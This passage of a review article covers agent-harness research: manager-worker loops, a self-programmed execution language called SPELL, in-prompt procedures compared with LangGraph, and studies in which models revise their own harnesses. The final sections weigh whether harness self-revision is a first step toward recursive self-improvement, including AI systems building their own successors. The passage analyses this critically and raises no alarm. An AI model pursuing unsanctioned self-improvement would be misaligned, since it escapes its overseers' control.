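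Qwen3.6-35B was the only model that did worse. On one problem, its brainstorming worker found the efficient method that the single call had used, but rejected it as too error-prone and chose a slower one. Another worker then introduced a bug when implementing the slower method.

Kimi's results suggest that the loop partly replaces reasoning. With reasoning off, a single call starts writing code immediately, while the manager's plan lets the model think first. With reasoning on, Kimi solved 86% in a single call, more than it ever did with a manager and reasoning off, and adding a manager brought no further improvement.

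The loop also helps models that fail to stop. Qwen3.8-27B hit the length limit in 150 of its 500 single calls, and in one run with a higher limit it repeated the same phrase 7,743 times. With a manager, a worker that runs too long is cut off, a fresh call summarises its partial work, and the next worker continues from there. Qwen3.6-35B, with reasoning on, returned programs for 34 problems in single calls, 26 of them correct, and for 68 problems with a manager, 44 of them correct. The whole gain came from finishing more often, since a smaller share of the returned programs was correct with a manager.

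### What would the same number of calls achieve?

Gao and colleagues say they did not compare the two methods at equal token use. With Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the team made about six calls per problem and cost $5.76 per pass over the 100 problems, about twice the $2.73 for single calls.

For roughly the same price, a user could make two separate calls and keep the better answer. If selection were perfect, the second call would need to solve 56% of the problems that the first one failed (8.8 ÷ 15.8) to reach 93.0%. That is a high share but possible, since about a quarter of the failed single calls returned no code at all, and a retry might fix many of those. Six attempts per problem would match the team's number of calls and cost nearly three times as much, but the five extra attempts together would need to solve the same 56%.

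The team used the example tests and the single calls did not, so a fair comparison would also run every separate attempt through those tests and return one that passes. The tests are unlikely to explain the whole gain, since Opus 5 gained seven points with the earlier loop, which had no tests, though in only one pass. The share of problems solved in at least one of the five single-call passes would give a first estimate of how much repetition can help.

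Some evidence suggests the gains may shrink. Gao and colleagues cite work by Tran and Kiela in which single agents beat teams on multi-step reasoning when both had the same budget of thinking tokens.

Flash-Next with a manager cost about 9% as much as single calls to Fable 5, but the evidence that it was more accurate is weak. Its lead of 2.6 points could easily be chance (p = 0.56 after correction for several comparisons), and it appeared only after repairs to the benchmark. Before the repairs, both scored 87.4%. The official grader had mishandled one common way of reading input, which Fable never used, and had accepted only one answer to some problems with several correct ones.

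### Writing the program that calls the model

In GVS5H, engineers decided that a manager plans, a worker brainstorms and so on. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, removes that fixed loop. The model's output is itself a program, which the harness simply runs. If the program ends with a call to the model, that call starts the next turn:

self-call(*prefix*) = evaluate(complete(*prefix*))

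The model completes the text in *prefix*, and the harness evaluates the result as code. That code can include another self-call and set its prefix. For example, to count errors in several logs, the model could write a program that reads the first log, keeps only the daily totals, and calls the model again with those totals and the name of the next log. An ordinary harness would usually keep the whole log in the conversation.

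Each new program normally includes the text of the previous one, so running it would repeat every old command, including the old self-call. To prevent this, O'Connor designed a programming language, SPELL, in which only the last expression of a program can act on the outside world. An expression becomes plain data once the model adds something after it.

To find out what models can do with this freedom, O'Connor gave GPT-5.4 three small games to organise, with eight trials of each:

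- In the auction, the program asks three copies for sealed bids and picks the highest. GPT-5.4 passed an audit of the program's records in all eight trials.
- In the relay game, called "telephone", each copy rephrases a sentence and passes it to the next. Only four trials passed.
- In twenty questions, one copy chooses a secret and the others question it, adding to a shared transcript. Seven trials passed.

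In a harder version, where copies run at the same time, GPT-5.4 passed 9 of 24 trials and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol passed 22. The skill seems to be improving quickly, though the games are simple and the instructions told the model what to organise.

On ordinary tasks, models hardly used it. Their programs mostly imitated a standard loop, with one self-call per turn. O'Connor saw only two attempts to delegate work to copies, both probably harmful, and telling the model to delegate did not help. But GPT-5.4 often discarded old tool output, as the instructions encouraged. On command-line tasks at medium reasoning effort, it used 7 million tokens, compared with 51 million in OpenAI's Codex harness.

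At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 solved 40 of 80 command-line tasks with SPELL and 43 with Codex, which cost about twice as much. On 300 software repairs, SPELL solved 171 at both medium and high effort, while Codex solved 172 at medium and 185 at high. On AppWorld, SPELL solved 42.1% of tasks and Codex 63.2%. These scores may understate what self-written control logic could do, because no model has been trained to use SPELL, whereas OpenAI probably trained GPT-5.4 with something close to Codex. For now, the scores give no reason to prefer self-written control logic, except perhaps to save tokens.

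### Following a procedure without an orchestrator

Many companies use a framework to steer a model through a fixed procedure for tasks such as booking a trip. The framework tracks the current step of the conversation, gives the model the instructions for that step, and makes an extra model call wherever the procedure branches. In *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) compared this with putting the whole procedure in the prompt and letting the model track its own progress.

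Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The framework was LangGraph. For each procedure, each version had 200 conversations with another copy of Sonnet, which played the customer.

| Procedure | Steps | Failures, whole procedure in prompt | Failures, LangGraph | Cost per conversation, prompt | Cost per conversation, LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 11.5% | 24.0% | $0.103 | $0.077 |
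| Zoom support | 14 | 0.5% | 9.0% | $0.076 | $0.054 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 5.0% | 17.0% | $0.223 | $0.174 |

A mistake early in an insurance claim could lead LangGraph to ask the wrong questions and reach the wrong decision about cover. In one travel booking, it asked the same question three times before offering any options. The version with the whole procedure made fewer model calls but cost more, because each call included the procedure. Even per successful conversation, it cost 12% to 29% more.

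Sonnet also judged the conversations and may have given higher scores to the freer style of its own unscripted replies, so Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rescore the conversations. The advantage in sounding natural mostly disappeared, but the advantages in completing the procedure, using the customer's information correctly and staying consistent remained for all three procedures.

The paper's title claims too much, though. The LangGraph version showed the model only the current step, so the experiment changed both who keeps track of the conversation and how much of the procedure the model can see. A harness that tracked the current step and also showed the model the whole procedure might do best. The customers were simulated, and the conversations involved no outside databases or tools. Dennis and colleagues also accept that weaker models may still need the guardrails.

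The result is another case of a harness limiting a capable model. But people wrote the procedure, so this tests whether the model can follow control logic, not whether it can design it.

### Revising its own harness

In earlier tests, a few models built harnesses for themselves. GPT-5.4-mini raised its score on questions about story characters from 48.8% to 68.1%, and GLM-5.2 raised its Evo-Bench score from 38.0 to 48.4. Two later studies make this their main experiment.

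*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) starts each of three models with a short prompt and basic file and command-line tools. In each round, the system groups the model's failed runs by cause. The same model then proposes several small edits to its harness, each aimed at one recurring failure, and the system tests each edit on two sets of tasks. It accepts an edit only if neither score falls and at least one rises.

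The model sees records from just one of the two sets. The table gives pass rates on the other, before and after revision.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8 → 38.1 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 48.5 → 50.0 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

The second set, which Zhang and colleagues call "held-out", is really a validation set, because its scores help decide which edits are kept. The acceptance rule rejects any edit that lowers either score, so an improvement in all nine combinations is less impressive than it sounds. Choosing edits by these scores also inflates them somewhat. The Terminal-Bench percentages are consistent with a set of only 21 tasks, each run twice, and GLM-5's gain on software repair is one extra success in 66 attempts.

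GLM-5 gained 37 points on 90 AppWorld tasks, which is far too large a gain to come only from picking the luckiest of a few edits. However, the starting harness was very basic, and the comparison doesn't include a human-built harness or extra attempts with the starting harness.

The edits are sensible and specific to each model. MiniMax M2.5 added an instruction to create a first version of the required file early, and a warning after 50 tool messages that it might be stuck. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B tended to repeat failed commands. In one run, it wrote the required program, failed several times to edit it, deleted it and stopped. Its revised harness forbids exact repeats and, after a tool error, reminds the model to create any missing file immediately.

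### When a model makes its own harness worse

Xu, whose study of one harness for many kinds of task appeared earlier, ran a stricter test. The final tasks did not influence the revisions, and the model worked inside the harness it was editing, so a change could also help or hinder its next round of edits. The system accepted any new version that stayed within a limit on added lines and completed a trial run, without comparing its score with the old version's.

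The scores are averages over unseen tasks from the five benchmarks used for revision. The engineers' harness is Claude Code for the GLM models and Codex for the GPT models.

| Model | Seed harness | Own revised harness | Engineers' harness | Gain from own revisions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 58.9 | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 60.6 | 59.6 | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) |
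| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 55.1 | 54.3 | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 37.2 | 54.8 | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

GPT-5.6 Luna misread the effects of a change it made in the first round, when it added code that deletes old messages once the history gets long. The deletions removed information it needed, so its runs became longer. Luna took the longer runs as a sign of pointless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three rounds. The deletions could remove the user's requests, as with GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulated bank, and Luna would then inspect its surroundings repeatedly until time ran out. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%.

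Codex raised Luna's score by 8.3 points, so Luna could benefit from a better harness, but it failed to build one itself. Weaker targets often gain more when a strong model builds for them. When models built for themselves, the weaker model of each family gained less, because it had to find the faults itself. This evidence covers only two families, though *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) describes an older result that fits. In STOP, a system that repeatedly rewrites its own improvement program, results got better with GPT-4 and worse with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

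The small Qwen3.5-35B-A3B doesn't fit this pattern. It had the lowest starting scores in *Self-Harness*, yet gained an average of 20 points. The most likely reason is that the *Self-Harness* system sorted the failures for the model, kept the edits small and rejected those that lowered a score. Such a check might well have stopped Luna, although with only 60 tasks per round, a small loss in one round could be mistaken for noise.

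### Is this a first step to recursive self-improvement?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system uses its abilities to improve the machinery that produces them, then repeats the process with the improved abilities. Weng, an AI researcher, expects this to start with models learning to improve harnesses by general methods, and thinks it unlikely to start with a model rewriting its own weights. Good harnesses would then let models automate AI research, which would produce better models. Lu and colleagues likewise call their Meta-Agent Challenge a proxy for recursive self-improvement.

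The case for this view is that building a harness and doing AI research need similar skills. Both involve diagnosing failures, forming a theory, writing code and measuring the result, all without help. The Meta-Agent Challenge measures one skill that a self-improvement loop would need, but it doesn't contain such a loop. Claude Opus 4.7 builds a harness for Haiku 4.5, and Opus is no better at building harnesses afterwards.

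How far a loop could go depends on whether its gains feed later gains. Suppose the first round adds *g* points and each later round adds a fraction *r* of what the round before it added. If *r* is below 1, the total gain approaches:

*g* ÷ (1 − *r*)

With a first gain of 5 points and *r* = 0.5, improvement stops at a total of 10 points. For improvement to continue until something else limits it, *r* must be at least 1. None of these studies measures *r*. Xu's set-up comes closest, since the model works in the harness it has revised. But the limit on edits fell from 500 added lines in the first round to 100 in the fifth, which would hide any acceleration.

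The best evidence that self-modification matters comes from Hyperagents, a system that can also rewrite the procedure it uses to make new agents. According to a summary in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Hyperagents barely improved at reviewing papers or designing rewards for robots when self-improvement was turned off. So it needed to edit its own procedure to improve much on those tasks, but this doesn't show that each gain made the next one larger.

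The main objection is that the weights stay fixed, so the harness can only bring out what the model can already do. Weng describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrote its own harness and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified. But in tests by Lin and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74% on the same benchmark before anyone revised its harness. The conditions differed, but using a newer model seems to have helped more than the rewriting did. Xu's two strongest models also ended up level with the engineers' harnesses, as one would expect near a ceiling set by the model, though five rounds may have been too few to go further.

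Xu's breakdown of the gains partly supports the objection. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out. The revised harness removed obstacles that had kept the model from doing what it already could. With GLM-5.3, more than half of the gain came from runs that had previously finished with a wrong answer. That looks more like better problem-solving, though the model may already have had that ability.

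One reply is that the weights need not stay fixed. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* points out that the records a harness produces can become training data for future models, so a better harness might lead to a better model. *A primer on self-improving agent harnesses* reports on a system that both revises the harness and trains the model. Revising the harness alone brought an average gain of 14.5%, and training the model as well added another 4.7%. These figures come from one system with one training method, so they don't show that training matters less in general. Weng also discusses SIA, which chooses between editing the harness and updating the weights, but considers its evidence provisional. The model being improved was much weaker than the ones directing the process, so SIA may mostly show that a strong model can help a weak one.

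The fixed-model objection no longer applies once the loop includes training, but the harness is then only one part of what improves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes full recursive self-improvement as systems able to build their own successors, and none of the harness studies comes close to that. Weng expects models to absorb many harness improvements over time, as they did with prompt tricks that newer models no longer need.

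A loop also needs a reliable measure of success. Weng notes that current methods work best where a program can check the answer. Much of AI research can't be checked this way, because it takes judgment to decide whether a question is worth asking or a surprising result is worth following up.

The feedback would be fairly easy to test. The same model could build harnesses once while running in the seed harness and once while running in its own revised harness, with the same target, tasks and budget. If the harnesses it built in the revised one scored no higher on new tasks, the model would have improved its work but not its ability to make further improvements.
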